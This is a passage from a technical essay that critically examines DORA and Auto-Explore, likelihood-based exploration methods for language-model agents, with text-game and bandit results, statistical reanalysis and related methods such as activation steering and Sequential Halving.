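It then rescales each quantity so that the lowest value among the candidates becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. With a tilde for the rescaled values, the score is

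$$s(a) = \alpha\,\tilde\mu(a) - (1-\alpha)\,\tilde\sigma^2(a), \qquad \alpha = 0.8 .$$

The mean measures the likelihood the model assigns to the command per token. The variance is high when some tokens are much less likely than others, a pattern Gurjar and colleagues observed in malformed or incoherent commands. With $\alpha = 0.8$, scores can range from −0.2 to 0.8.

Finally, the program draws one command at random, with probability

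$$P_\lambda(a) = \frac{\exp(\lambda s(a))}{\sum_{a'}\exp(\lambda s(a'))} .$$

This has the same form as the temperature formula, with lambda in place of $1/\tau$ and whole commands in place of tokens. If the score were the log-probability of the whole command, the chance of choosing each command would be proportional to its original probability raised to the power of lambda.

Suppose four candidates have scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0:

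| Score | Chance at lambda 0 | Chance at lambda 2.5 | Chance at lambda 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.006 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.0003 |

The choice is more random when the list is full. If 20 candidates have scores evenly spaced between 0 and 0.8, the top one has an 11% chance of being chosen at lambda 2.5 and a 34% chance at lambda 10. The median lambda the models chose in the games was 2.5. At that setting, one of the ten best candidates is chosen 74% of the time, compared with 50% if the choice were purely random. DORA therefore favors likely commands but usually doesn't pick the most likely one.

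### Choosing at random from the same kind of list

To find out whether this tilt matters, Gurjar and colleagues replaced it with a uniform random choice. The rest of Auto-Explore stayed the same. They ran this test on Qwen-2.5 7B:

| Method | TextWorld | TextWorldExpress | AlfWorld | ScienceWorld | Jericho |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 29.20 | 48.93 | 0.00 | 13.49 | 0.66 |
| Random choice from the list | 15.33 | 44.88 | 0.00 | 11.47 | 0.45 |
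| Auto-Explore | 45.40 | 51.17 | 2.78 | 19.01 | 1.42 |

Choosing at random among the candidate commands scored lower than zero-shot prompting in every environment except AlfWorld, where both scored zero. A varied list of candidates is therefore not enough, and choosing from it at random can be worse than not exploring.

Small differences in selection accumulate over a game, which could explain how DORA's moderate tilt toward higher-scoring commands produces a 30-point gap in TextWorld. Suppose that on each exploratory turn, the lowest-scoring of the 20 candidates would ruin the meal. A random choice picks it 5% of the time, compared with 1.5% for DORA with evenly spaced scores and a lambda of 2.5. Over 40 exploratory turns, about as many as Qwen takes in a 100-turn TextWorld game, the chance of never picking such a command is 13% with random choice and 54% with DORA. If this is roughly what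 happens, the score helps mainly by making bad commands less likely, not by finding the best one.

Gurjar and colleagues describe the two agents' exploration rates as comparable, which is true in four of the environments but not in Jericho, where the random agent explored on 54% of turns and Auto-Explore on 13%. An agent that makes poor choices gets stuck more often, which probably leads it to explore more, so part of the random agent's loss may come from exploring too much.

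The ablation also leaves out the opposite extreme, an agent that always takes the top-scored unused command. If that agent did as well as Auto-Explore, lambda would be unnecessary, and the useful part of the method would be blocking used commands and taking the highest-scored one left.

### The weight between mean and variance

Gurjar and colleagues chose the value of $\alpha$ on the hard five-arm bandit, using scheduled DORA and Llama-3.1 8B, then kept it for the games. The regret figures match their 200-round experiments:

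| $\alpha$ | Average reward | Runs with a suffix failure | Best-arm fraction | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (mean only) | 0.496 | 5% | 0.516 | 19.34 |
| 0.8 | 0.521 | 0% | 0.618 | 15.26 |
| 0.6 | 0.509 | 5% | 0.584 | 16.63 |
| 0.4 | 0.506 | 5% | 0.540 | 18.40 |
| 0.2 | 0.500 | 5% | 0.528 | 18.90 |
| 0 (variance only) | 0.511 | 0% | 0.577 | 16.92 |

They conclude that 0.8 gives the best balance, but the evidence is thin. A project page by Gurjar and colleagues has an earlier version of the table, with a regret of 16.61 at 0.8 and the same figures for every other setting. In that version, 0.8 led 0.6 by only 0.02, so nearly all of its present lead of 1.37 comes from the change to that one figure. Each setting had 20 runs, so a suffix failure rate of 5% is a single run. The results also don't follow a smooth pattern, since using only the variance did better than three of the settings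 that include the mean.

There is also a structural reason why the bandit can reveal little about $\alpha$. The possible answers there differ only in the color of the button, as in "I will press blue button". Suppose the color is one token with log-probability $\ell$, and the other tokens in an answer of $N$ tokens are nearly certain, with log-probabilities near 0. Then

$$\mu = \frac{\ell}{N}, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{(N-1)\,\ell^2}{N^2} .$$

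A less likely color lowers the mean and raises the variance, so both terms rank the buttons in the same order, and changing $\alpha$ changes only how far apart the scores are. In a game, where commands differ in length and in several words, the two terms can rank them differently, and the best weight may be quite different.

### What the score measures

DORA's sampling rule is Boltzmann exploration, a standard method in reinforcement learning. In the standard version, the agent learns from experience to estimate the reward that each action will eventually bring, and uses that estimate as the score. DORA has no such estimate, so Gurjar and colleagues use the model's own likelihood as a practical substitute, which they acknowledge is not an exact measure of uncertainty.

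Likely commands are often sensible because the model's probabilities reflect the game's history and general knowledge about kitchens. But a likely command can also be unhelpful. When a model is stuck repeating "take pepper", the repetition itself makes that command likely. The score also has no equivalent of UCB's bonus, so a command gains no credit for being untested or for answering an open question about the game. Only the removal step adds novelty, and the score then favors the most conventional of the remaining commands.

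The variance term can work against exploration, because it penalizes a sensible command with one unlikely word in the same way as a malformed one. Suppose the candidates include "open the wooden door" and "open the wooden box". The model gives "open", "the" and "wooden" a probability of 0.9 each, then gives 0.9 to "door" and 0.05 to "box". The second command has a lower mean log-probability, −0.83 against −0.11, and a higher variance, 1.57 against 0, so both terms count against it even though it is well formed. If these were the only two candidates, the box command would score −0.2 and the door command 0.8, and at lambda 2.5 the agent would open the box only 8% of the time.

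Rescaling the scores within each list also removes information about how confident the model is overall. The most likely candidate gets a mean of 1 and the least likely gets 0, whether the model gives them very different probabilities or nearly equal ones. In DORA, only the model's choice of lambda can reflect that confidence.

Wording also affects the score. With the same probabilities, the shorter "open box" has a mean of −1.55, much worse than the −0.83 of "open the wooden box", because the predictable words in the longer version raise the average. Different wordings of one idea also split its probability, a problem that *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes for multiple-choice questions. For example, "computer" and "PC" divide the probability of the same idea, so each looks less likely than the idea is. The paper's remedy is to adjust each answer's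 score for how likely that answer is in that kind of task in general. A similar adjustment in DORA would lower the scores of commands that fit almost any room, such as "look", relative to those that fit the current one.

Duplicate commands make an action more likely to be drawn. If "take pepper", "get pepper" and "pick up pepper" all appear in the list, the same action has three chances of selection. At a low lambda, duplicates can affect the choice more than the scores do.

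In *Keep CALM and Explore*, Yao, Rao and colleagues (2020) trained a language model on records of people playing text games and used it to suggest a few commands at each turn. A reinforcement-learning agent then learned from the game's rewards which of these to prefer. On Jericho games that the language model had not seen, average scores were 69% higher, in relative terms, than those of the best earlier system. Unlike DORA, which avoids training, this older system can learn that an unlikely command earns rewards, but it has to play for much longer than 100 turns.

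DORA also needs token probabilities, which most closed models don't provide, so Gurjar and colleagues could test only open models and not the strongest players. In the latest TALES results from Cui and colleagues, eight of the ten best models score 100% in TextWorld with a plain prompt, so DORA can't raise their scores there. There is much more room for improvement on the human-written games in Jericho, where the best model, GPT-6 Astra, reaches only 24.9% in 100 turns.

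### When different situations have the same text

The removal step treats two turns as the same situation if the game printed the same text, but the same text can appear in many places.

AlfWorld is the clearest case, because it answers every failed command with "Nothing happens". Suppose the agent sees that reply and then types "open drawer 3" from across the room, which also fails. Later it walks to drawer 3, misnames an object and sees "Nothing happens" again. The right command is now "open drawer 3", but on an exploratory turn the program deletes it because the agent has already used it after that text. As the game goes on, the program blocks more and more commands after any failure, including ones that have become useful.

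Rooms cause a milder version of the problem. An agent may go east from a hallway to see the kitchen, come back, find a carrot elsewhere and need to go east again. If the hallway's description hasn't changed, the program removes "go east". The agent can still type it on a greedy turn, so the removal matters less for a model that seldom explores, but Qwen-2.5 7B and Llama-3.1 70B explored on most of their AlfWorld turns.

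The program can also make the opposite error and allow a command that has just failed. When "take pepper" fails, the latest text changes from the kitchen's description to an error message. The agent has not yet used "take pepper" after that message, so the program allows it once more. If a game adds a random remark or a turn counter to its text, the program could allow the same failed command indefinitely.

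*Revisiting the Roles of "Text" in Text Games* (2022) describes identifying the agent's current situation as a general difficulty in these games. An agent that uses too little information confuses different situations, while one that uses too much of the history fails to recognize the same situation when it gets there another way. The paper addresses this by adding a map of nearby rooms and the most recent description of every known location.

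*RewardFlow* (Feng, Han and colleagues, 2026) trains agents in ALFWorld by connecting several attempts at one task, which raises the same question. It identifies a situation from the task, the latest text and the relevant history, and leaves out invalid actions when linking situations. DORA could use a simple version of this by recording the agent's last known location and what it was carrying. "Nothing happens" at the fridge would then no longer count as the same situation as "Nothing happens" at the drawer.

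Blocking too many commands may still do less harm than allowing endless repeats. Auto-Explore greatly reduced Llama-3.1 8B's loops in AlfWorld, although the loop count also treats situations with the same text as identical, so it may include some sensible retries.

### Asking the model for probabilities

Verbalized Sampling avoids the need for token probabilities by prompting the model to write several responses, each with a numerical probability. Zhang and colleagues developed it for creative writing and similar tasks, where models trained on human preferences tend to give the same few answers.

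They trace this sameness partly to the people who rate responses during training, who prefer familiar text. In their model, the reward for a response $y$ is its true quality plus a bonus for being typical:

$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + w \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this training and $w$ is the strength of the bias. They compared 6,874 pairs of responses that raters had judged equally correct, and estimated $w$ at about 0.6. Training keeps the new model close to the old one with a penalty of strength $\beta$. Among responses of equal quality, the trained model then has

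$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{w}{\beta} .$$

If $\gamma$ is 2, a response that was twice as likely as another becomes four times as likely. The effect is like lowering the temperature for whole responses, and it may help explain why a game agent keeps choosing the same obvious command. The raters judged ordinary text rather than game commands, so the link to games is a conjecture.

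In creative writing, the method raised diversity to between 1.6 and 2.1 times that of direct prompting. Human raters also compared it with a plain list, the kind of prompt that DORA uses, on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One response at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
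| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, the list alone accounts for nearly all of the gain. Commands are also short, so adding probabilities might help little with them. A later comparison in *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) supports this. On simple questions with many correct answers, Llama 8B gave up to 100 answers, which covered 94% of the correct ones when it included probabilities and 92% when it didn't. For GPT-4o, the figures were 87% and 93%.

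The stated probabilities could still help choose among candidates. In simulated conversations, Zhang and colleagues had to pick one response per turn, much as a game agent picks one command. Drawing from a fixed list of five in proportion to the stated probabilities worked well. This sampling could also replace DORA's score in closed models. The prompt can also request only responses with a probability below some threshold, and lowering the threshold increases diversity.

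Neither option identifies which commands are most useful, because a stated probability still reflects how typical a command is. The method may also work less well for game agents built on small models. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones, and the basic version reduced writing quality more in the smaller models.

### Changing the model's internal state

In *Controlling Large Language Model Agents with Entropic Activation Steering*, Rahn, D'Oro and Bellemare (2024) change the numbers the model computes as it processes and generates text, rather than the prompt or the sampling. Their agent chooses between two buttons with noisy rewards and writes a short thought before each choice.

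The agent soon committed to one button even when both had the same average reward. Raising the temperature made almost no difference until it was so high that the model could no longer write a valid answer. To see why, the researchers stopped the model after each token of its reply and had it complete the reply 20 times from that point. Early in an example run, individual words in the model's thought changed which button it was likely to press. By round 17 it chose the same button whatever the thought contained, so using temperature to vary the thought did not change the choice.

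Their method first finds a direction in the model's internal state that goes with indecision. They collect prompts from many runs and have the model answer each one 25 times. The spread of its choices gives an entropy $h$, which is 0 if it always picks the same button and about 0.69 if it picks each half the time. They also record the model's activations $z$, a long list of numbers from one of its middle layers, at the end of the prompt. The *steering vector* is an average of these activations, weighted by entropy:

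$$u = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{k}\sum_{t} h_t^k\left(z_t^k - \bar z^k\right),$$

where $k$ numbers the runs, $t$ the rounds, $\bar z^k$ is the average activation in run $k$, and $Z$ is the sum of the entropies. During later play, they add a multiple of $u$ to the activations at every token that the model writes.

With the vector added, the agent's choices became much more varied and it was slower to commit to one option. Its reasoning also changed. In one example, the unsteered model wrote that a good result justified its confidence in Button 2, while the steered model, given the same history, wrote that both buttons were quite variable and tried Button 1. A shuffled copy of the vector had no effect, so the change came from the vector's specific direction rather than from disturbing the model in general. A vector built from the button task also worked when the prompt described slot machines.

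The steering results are good evidence that the two models tested, Mixtral-8x7B and DBRX, represent something like uncertainty about what to do. They are much weaker evidence of better exploration, because they mainly measure how varied the choices are, not how much reward the agent earns. The button task also supplies both options. In a text game, steering might make an agent more willing to try something else, but the method doesn't check that the new command is valid or unused. Steering also requires access to the model's activations, an even stricter requirement than access to token probabilities.

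### Varying the plan before the command

An agent that changes its plan usually issues a different command, which may not happen if it changes only its wording. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea in reinforcement learning by having the model write a short strategy at a high temperature, then its reasoning and action at a lower one. In the kitchen, the strategies might be "look for the pepper in closed containers" and "search the garden". Each leads to a different command, which the model can still write with less randomness.

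In one of their examples, an agent operating a phone has to change a file's extension through a drop-down menu. When the researchers sampled 16 actions in the ordinary way, the agent tapped slightly different points on the file name. With varied strategies, its taps covered several parts of the dialog box, including the menu.

After a failure, the training program also sometimes shows the model its strategy and prompts it to critique that strategy and write a new one. After a success, it sometimes prompts the model for a new strategy inspired by the one that worked. The failures were more useful than the successes.

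The researchers compared this with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, and gave both the same instruction to write a strategy first. The differences therefore come from the mixed temperatures and the reflection. On tasks outside the training set, the success rates were:

| Environment | Before training | GRPO | Strategy-guided exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 13.5% | 22.0% | 29.2% |
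| Phone control | 16.7% | 21.9% | 36.7% |
| Household tasks in text | 42.6% | 46.0% | 60.8% |
| Using apps through code | 47.8% | 49.3% | 66.6% |

The household tasks are the closest to a text game, although that agent chooses from high-level skills such as picking up an object. In a separate coding experiment, using a single temperature throughout, whether high or normal, worked less well.

Most of these gains required training, which DORA avoids, but the mixed temperatures also helped an untrained model. With 16 tries at each coding problem, it solved the most problems when it used a high temperature for strategies and a lower one for the rest. A problem counted as solved if any try succeeded, which rewards variety more than a single 100-turn game does. In a game, a bad strategy uses up turns and may cause permanent damage.

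Writing a strategy before every action also takes extra computation, and the model must be able to generate good strategies. With a 600-million-parameter model, the method barely helped, and the success rate stayed close to zero.

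## Prompted agents and bandit algorithms on the same bandit

Gurjar and colleagues ran a language model and four classical rules on the hard five-arm bandit. They used scheduled DORA, in which a fixed curve sets lambda, which is a different method from the one used for the text games.

### The button task

The prompt describes the model as "a bandit algorithm" facing five colored buttons, and gives the number of rounds and the goal of maximizing total reward. It contains no hint to explore and no request for reasoning. Before each press, the model gets a summary of each button's press count and average reward. An untried button is listed with a count of zero and no average.

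The model must answer in the form "I will press blue button", changing only the color. Any other answer is invalid, so it earns no reward and adds 0.2 to the regret.

The temperature baselines draw this answer from the model in the ordinary way. Scheduled DORA instead scores a list of candidate answers and draws one, as in the games, with lambda rising from 0 to 40 over the run. Scores lie between −0.2 and 0.8, so the model's favorite can lead the others by at most 1. If all five buttons are in the list, the chance of pressing the favorite is therefore at most

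$$\frac{e^{\lambda}}{e^{\lambda}+4}.$$

| Share of the run completed | Lambda | Highest possible chance of pressing the favorite |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 20% |
| 20% | 0.5 | 28% |
| 40% | 1.7 | 59% |
| 50% | 3.0 | 84% |
| 60% | 5.2 | 98% |
| 80% | 14.5 | over 99.9% |

For the first fifth of the run, the agent presses buttons almost at random, regardless of the model's output. In the last third, it can follow that output almost every time.

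### Results over 500 rounds

The table shows the results for Llama-3.1 8B, averaged over 20 runs for each language-model method and 1,000 for each classical rule.

| Method | Regret | Best-arm fraction | Runs with a suffix failure | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 17.6 | 0.824 | 1.1% | 0.564 |
| Thompson sampling | 25.7 | 0.743 | 0% | 0.548 |
| Scheduled DORA | 28.7 | 0.703 | 0% | 0.538 |
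| Temperature 1.5 | 34.6 | 0.675 | 0% | 0.518 |
| Temperature falling from 2 to 0 | 37.2 | 0.698 | 0% | 0.484 |
| Epsilon-greedy, decaying | 45.0 | 0.550 | 23% | 0.509 |
| Greedy | 48.5 | 0.515 | 46.5% | 0.503 |
| Temperature 1 | 86.9 | 0.131 | 85% | 0.422 |
| Temperature 0 or 0.7 | 90.0 | 0.100 | 90% | 0.414 |

Scheduled DORA had the lowest regret of the language-model methods and came fairly close to Thompson sampling, but its regret was 63% higher than UCB's. It also beat the weak, fast-decaying version of epsilon-greedy.

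UCB and Thompson sampling are strong reference points, but not the theoretical upper bounds that Gurjar and colleagues call them. An agent that happened to press the best button every time would have no regret, and scheduled DORA beats Thompson sampling in shorter runs.

With a falling temperature, the agent chose the best arm almost as often as DORA, but its regret was 8.5 higher. Invalid answers probably explain the difference. On this bandit, a best-arm fraction of 0.698 should give a regret of 30.2. The reported 37.2 fits if the fraction counts only valid answers and about 50 of the 500 answers were invalid. The average reward, which an invalid answer lowers more than a bad button does, gives an estimate of about 52 invalid answers.

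If this is right, the two methods led to about equally good choices over 500 rounds whenever the falling temperature produced a usable answer. Applying the temperature only to the choice among the five color words would be a simple way to prevent invalid answers. This version would be a fairer comparison for DORA, but Gurjar and colleagues did not test it.

### The model that kept its first choice

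The results in the temperature-0 row look consistent with a model that picks one button at the start and never switches. Such a run has a regret of either 0 or 100. If two runs chose the best button and 18 chose bad ones, the average regret would be 90, the best-arm fraction 0.1 and the suffix failure rate 90%. The reported figures match these values to three decimal places.

The same pattern fits the temperature-0 results for both models over 200 rounds. It also fits the result on a nine-arm bandit, where the average regret over 20 such runs would have to be a multiple of 1.25, as the reported average of 131.25 is.

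This is an inference. The published results are averages and don't list the presses in each run, so the failed runs could include some switching between bad buttons. But a replay on Gurjar and colleagues' project page shows the temperature-0 model staying on one poor button.

A model like this does worse than the greedy rule, which tries every button once. The summary shows the model four buttons with a count of zero, but it apparently doesn't press them even when the button it chose gives poor rewards. Its regret is also above the 80 expected from random pressing, but that difference is probably luck, since two successes in 20 runs would not be unusual if the first choice is right one time in five.

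Temperature 0.7 gave exactly the same figures as temperature 0, which suggests that Llama assigned almost all the probability to one option. Raising the temperature to 1 changed little. DORA counters this by rescaling the scores within each list, so a button with almost no chance under the model's own probabilities can have nearly a one-in-five chance of being chosen early in the run.

Surprisingly, with Qwen-2.5 7B, even the falling temperature, which starts at 2, gave the same figures as temperature 0 over 200 rounds. A filter that removes unlikely tokens before sampling could explain this, if Qwen gave nearly all the probability to one color.

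Some newer models also try few buttons. On a five-arm bandit whose button names implied a ranking, Austin and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B had tried an average of only 1.1 buttons by turn 9. When the names were misleading, it incurred 97% of the maximum possible regret. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite tried three of the five buttons even when the names were helpful. The names make this a different test, but the difference between the two models suggests that the results in the temperature-0 row depend a good deal on the model.

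The prompt probably matters too. GPT-4's successful prompt from 2024 combined a summary with a hint and a request for reasoning. Llama received a summary without the other two, so its regret of 90 does not show the best that prompting can do.

### Why the ranking changes with the length of the run

Over 200 rounds, scheduled DORA finished slightly ahead of Thompson sampling with both models:

| Method | Regret | Best-arm fraction | Runs with a suffix failure |
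|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 13.7 | 0.658 | 1.7% |
| Scheduled DORA, Qwen-2.5 7B | 14.7 | 0.634 | 0% |
| Scheduled DORA, Llama-3.1 8B | 15.3 | 0.618 | 0% |
| Thompson sampling | 17.6 | 0.560 | 0.2% |
| Greedy | 20.3 | 0.494 | 46.6% |
| Falling temperature, Llama-3.1 8B | 21.7 | 0.505 | 10% |
| Epsilon-greedy, decaying | 22.4 | 0.441 | 29% |
| Temperature 1.5, Llama-3.1 8B | 28.5 | 0.301 | 25% |
| Temperature 0, either model | 36.0 | 0.100 | 90% |

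Gurjar and colleagues attribute the change at 500 rounds to Thompson sampling's guarantee, which grows stronger with more samples, but DORA's schedule is at least as important.

Thompson sampling plays the first 200 rounds the same way regardless of the run's length. It presses bad buttons about 88 times in those rounds and only about 40 times in the next 300. DORA scales its lambda schedule to the length of the run. At round 200 of a 200-round run, lambda is 40 and the agent presses the model's preferred button, but at round 200 of a 500-round run, lambda is 1.7 and the agent presses a different button at least 41% of the time, even if the model has already identified the best one.

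The highest possible chance of pressing the favorite, averaged over the whole curve, is 69%. If all five buttons are always in the list, the agent must spend at least 31% of any run on other buttons. Its minimum expected regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, from 12.4 at 200 rounds to 30.9 at 500. Thompson sampling's regret grows much more slowly, so it must eventually be lower than the agent's.

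*Boltzmann Exploration Done Right* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues, 2017) supports this explanation with a theoretical analysis of a rule of the same form, which uses each arm's average reward as its score. The paper shows that under a steadily rising schedule, the rule either keeps choosing bad arms after it has good estimates or commits too early and never recovers.

Their proof of the second failure uses two arms, one that always gives a reward of 0.5 and a better one that gives 0 or 1. If the better arm starts with a few zeros and the schedule rises too fast, the chance of trying it again shrinks so quickly that the agent may never return to it. DORA explores loosely for a long time at the start, which makes this unlikely but wastes more presses.

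Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues also give a schedule that stays flat at first, then jumps, and achieves near-optimal regret. Setting it requires knowing the number of rounds and the gap between the arms. For the hard five-arm bandit over 500 rounds, their formula puts the flat phase at about 34,000 rounds, so the guarantee has no practical use at this scale. They get better results by adding random noise to each arm's average and shrinking the noise as the arm is tried more often. The noise gives rarely tried arms more of a chance, as UCB's bonus does, but DORA's score has no such bonus.

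The effect of run length is stranger at temperature 1.5, where the model chose the best arm in 30% of rounds in the short runs and 67.5% in the long ones. If the first 200 rounds of the long runs were like the short runs, the model must have chosen the best arm in about 90% of the later rounds, even though the temperature stayed the same. The prompt states the run length, which may have affected the model's behavior. With only 20 runs at each length, some of the difference could also be chance.

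### Nine arms

The third test used Llama-3.1 8B for 500 rounds on a bandit with nine arms and mean rewards from 0.10 to 0.60:

| Method | Regret | Best-arm fraction | Runs with a suffix failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 30.8 | 0.650 | 3% |
| Thompson sampling | 43.3 | 0.550 | 0% |
| Scheduled DORA | 45.9 | 0.502 | 5% |
| Greedy | 46.7 | 0.450 | 52% |
| Epsilon-greedy, decaying | 57.0 | 0.380 | 42% |
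| Temperature 0 | 131.3 | 0.050 | 95% |

DORA and greedy have roughly equal regret, even though greedy stopped pressing the best arm in half its runs and DORA did so in one of 20. Greedy can often settle on an arm with an average reward of 0.50 or 0.45, which adds only 0.10 or 0.15 regret per round. DORA chooses nearly at random at first, so it also presses the arms that average 0.10 and 0.20. Each wrong press added an average of 0.18 regret for DORA and 0.17 for greedy.

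This is the only bandit in the study with different mean rewards, and DORA lost nearly all of its lead over greedy there. Avoiding suffix failures helps less when the second-best option is almost as good as the best. This may often be the case in text games when several commands make progress, but not when a single door leads to the rest of the game.

### How much the model contributes

Scheduled DORA explores because a program makes it press buttons at random, much as epsilon-greedy does. The model only ranks the buttons. Random presses early in the run give every button a reasonably accurate average, so later the model mostly has to pick the button with the highest average.

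Gurjar and colleagues did not test the same lambda schedule applied directly to the averages in the summary, without a language model. The model may therefore be unnecessary, and the results can't separate the value of Llama's preferences from the value of the schedule.

A crude program that presses each button 30 times and then stays with the one that has the best average would have a regret of about 35. This equals the result at temperature 1.5 and is only 6 above scheduled DORA. The first 150 presses add 24 to the regret. By a normal approximation, the program then picks the right button about 84% of the time, so mistakes add about 11 over the remaining 350 rounds.

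*Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (2026) includes a similar control, which chose arms at random with probabilities based on their estimated mean rewards. On ten-arm bandits over 1,000 rounds, it had higher regret than UCB and Thompson sampling across 256 runs. The control used a plain softmax, so the result doesn't show how well DORA's rising curve would work with averages.

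The prompt also supplies the counts and averages that a bandit algorithm would compute. Gurjar and colleagues write that DORA approaches UCB and Thompson sampling "without any bandit-specific statistics". DORA's selection formula doesn't use these numbers directly, but the model reads them before every choice. UCB needs only these numbers and its bonus formula, and the successes and failures that Thompson sampling uses can be calculated from them.

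This help lowers regret more when it does more of the calculation for the model. In the delegation study, Choi and colleagues measured a regret of 20.0 with the ordinary prompt, which already included success rates, and 13.5 with the UCB formula added. When a calculator supplied finished UCB scores, regret fell to 9.9, almost the same as UCB's 9.8.

Scheduled DORA is somewhere in between, because the model still has to turn the averages into a preference. The temperature baselines received the same summary and did much worse, so the summary can't explain DORA's lead over them. Running DORA with the raw list of presses instead would show how much it depends on the summary.

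A text game has no summary equivalent to a bandit's average reward for each arm. Krishnamurthy and colleagues point out that averages compress the history little when there are many arms or situations, because an agent may try each combination only a few times.

### Tuning on the test bandit

Gurjar and colleagues chose the growth constant $k$ in the same way as alpha, on the hard five-arm bandit over 200 rounds with Llama. A larger $k$ keeps lambda low for longer:

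| $k$ | Lambda halfway through | Average reward | Best-arm fraction | Regret | Runs with a suffix failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.8 | 0.524 | 0.732 | 13.8 | 5% |
| 5 | 3.0 | 0.521 | 0.618 | 15.3 | 0% |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.487 | 0.557 | 17.7 | 0% |

They preferred $k=5$ because it had no suffix failures, although $k=4$ had lower regret. With 20 runs per setting, that choice depended on a single run. The figures for $k=4$ are also inconsistent, since a best-arm fraction of 0.732 over 200 rounds should give a regret of 10.7.

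The Llama result of 15.3 in the 200-round comparison therefore comes from settings chosen on that same problem. This tends to make a method look a little better than it is, because the chosen settings may have scored well partly by luck. UCB and Thompson sampling had no comparable tuning. The Qwen and 500-round tests are somewhat fairer, though they use the same mean rewards. DORA's curve also depends on when the run will end, which has to be known in advance. UCB and Thompson sampling don't require this.

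### The error in twenty runs

The bandit results do not include error margins. Suppose regret varies between 500-round runs with a standard deviation of 10, which is the regret added by 50 extra presses of bad buttons. The average of 20 runs would then have a standard error of $10/\sqrt{20}$, or 2.2, and the 95% interval for scheduled DORA's mean regret would be about 24 to 33.

That interval includes Thompson sampling's 25.7 but excludes the scores of UCB, epsilon-greedy and greedy. DORA's lead of 5.9 over temperature 1.5 is 1.9 standard errors, which is suggestive but not firm evidence of a difference. The standard deviation would have to be below about 6.5 to distinguish DORA clearly from Thompson sampling.

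Over 200 rounds, DORA's regret was lower than Thompson sampling's by 2.3 with Llama and 2.9 with Qwen. A standard deviation of 5 would give DORA's regret a margin of error of about 2.3 either way. A lead with both models is better evidence than a lead with one, but an earlier table on Gurjar and colleagues' project page puts the lead with Llama at only 0.6. The safest reading is that the two methods perform about equally well at this length.

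Zero suffix failures in 20 runs is also limited evidence, since it is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 14%. UCB failed in 1.1% of its 1,000 runs over 500 rounds, and at that rate about four in five batches of 20 runs would contain no failures.

Rare failures can have a large effect on average regret. Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, proved that algorithms optimized for low expected regret have a very heavy-tailed regret distribution, in which a few runs have extremely high regret. The theorem doesn't cover DORA, but it is a good reason to run any method more than 20 times before calling it safe.

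### Five buttons and the rule against repeats

Gurjar and colleagues don't explain how DORA's rule against reusing a command at the same observation works on a bandit. If every round counted as the same observation, the agent would run out of buttons after five presses. If the summary counted as the observation, it would change after every press, so the rule would never remove a button. Either they switched the rule off or it had no effect, so the bandit results provide no evidence about one of the most important parts of the game version.

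The contents of the candidate lists are also unclear. If every list contained all five buttons, even a model that knew the best button from the start would have an expected regret of 30.9 over 500 rounds. The reported regret of 28.7 is too far below this to be due to chance. The lists may have left out some buttons or repeated others, or the settings may have differed from the published ones.

### The missing comparison with Auto-Explore

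Gurjar and colleagues didn't run Auto-Explore on a bandit or test a bandit algorithm in the games, so neither experiment compares UCB or Thompson sampling with a model that decides for itself when to explore.

Scheduled DORA's results are a poor guide to how Auto-Explore would do with the buttons. In TextWorld, Llama-3.1 8B chose to explore on only 4% of its turns. With the buttons, its greedy turns would use temperature 0, which appears to have kept it on its first button for 500 rounds. At the same 4% rate, it would make about 20 exploratory presses in a run, and only if it detected that there was more to learn.

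## Finding the best option with a fixed number of tries

Regret includes the loss from every bad choice in a bandit run, but in some searches only the final choice matters. *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) gives the example of a company testing formulas for a skin cream. Testing a bad formula wastes only the effort of measuring it, as long as the company ends up selling a good one.

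In best-arm identification with a *fixed budget*, an algorithm has a set number of tests to find the option, or arm, with the highest mean reward. No algorithm is best for every problem of this kind. Goldberger (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification*, compared algorithms with an ideal tester who knows each arm's mean reward in advance and divides the tests among the arms in the best fixed proportions. With three or more arms, no algorithm can match this tester on every problem. For five arms with normally distributed rewards, the proof implies that any algorithm will, on some problems, need about 1.4 times as many tests as the ideal tester to reach the same very low error rate.

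*Sequential Halving* is a good practical method. It divides the tests between several stages. In each stage, it tests all remaining options equally often and then drops the worse half. With eight options and 60 tests, it tests each option twice, then the best four options five times each, then the last two options 10 times each.

An agent can't test every option when there are more options than tests. Zhao, Stephens and colleagues (2022) call this the data-poor regime in *Revisiting Simple Regret*. They run Sequential Halving on random subsets of the options to find a good one rather than the best. An agent in a text game is in the same position because it can try only a tiny fraction of the possible commands.

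### Exploration loss and selection loss

An agent can end up with a poor option because it never tested a good one, or because it tested a good one and then chose another. Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, measure these separately. If $v^*$ is the value of the best option that exists, $v_{\text{tested}}$ the value of the best one the agent tested, and $v_{\text{pick}}$ the value of its final pick, then

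$$v^* - v_{\text{pick}} = \underbrace{(v^* - v_{\text{tested}})}_{\text{exploration loss}} + \underbrace{(v_{\text{tested}} - v_{\text{pick}})}_{\text{selection loss}} .$$

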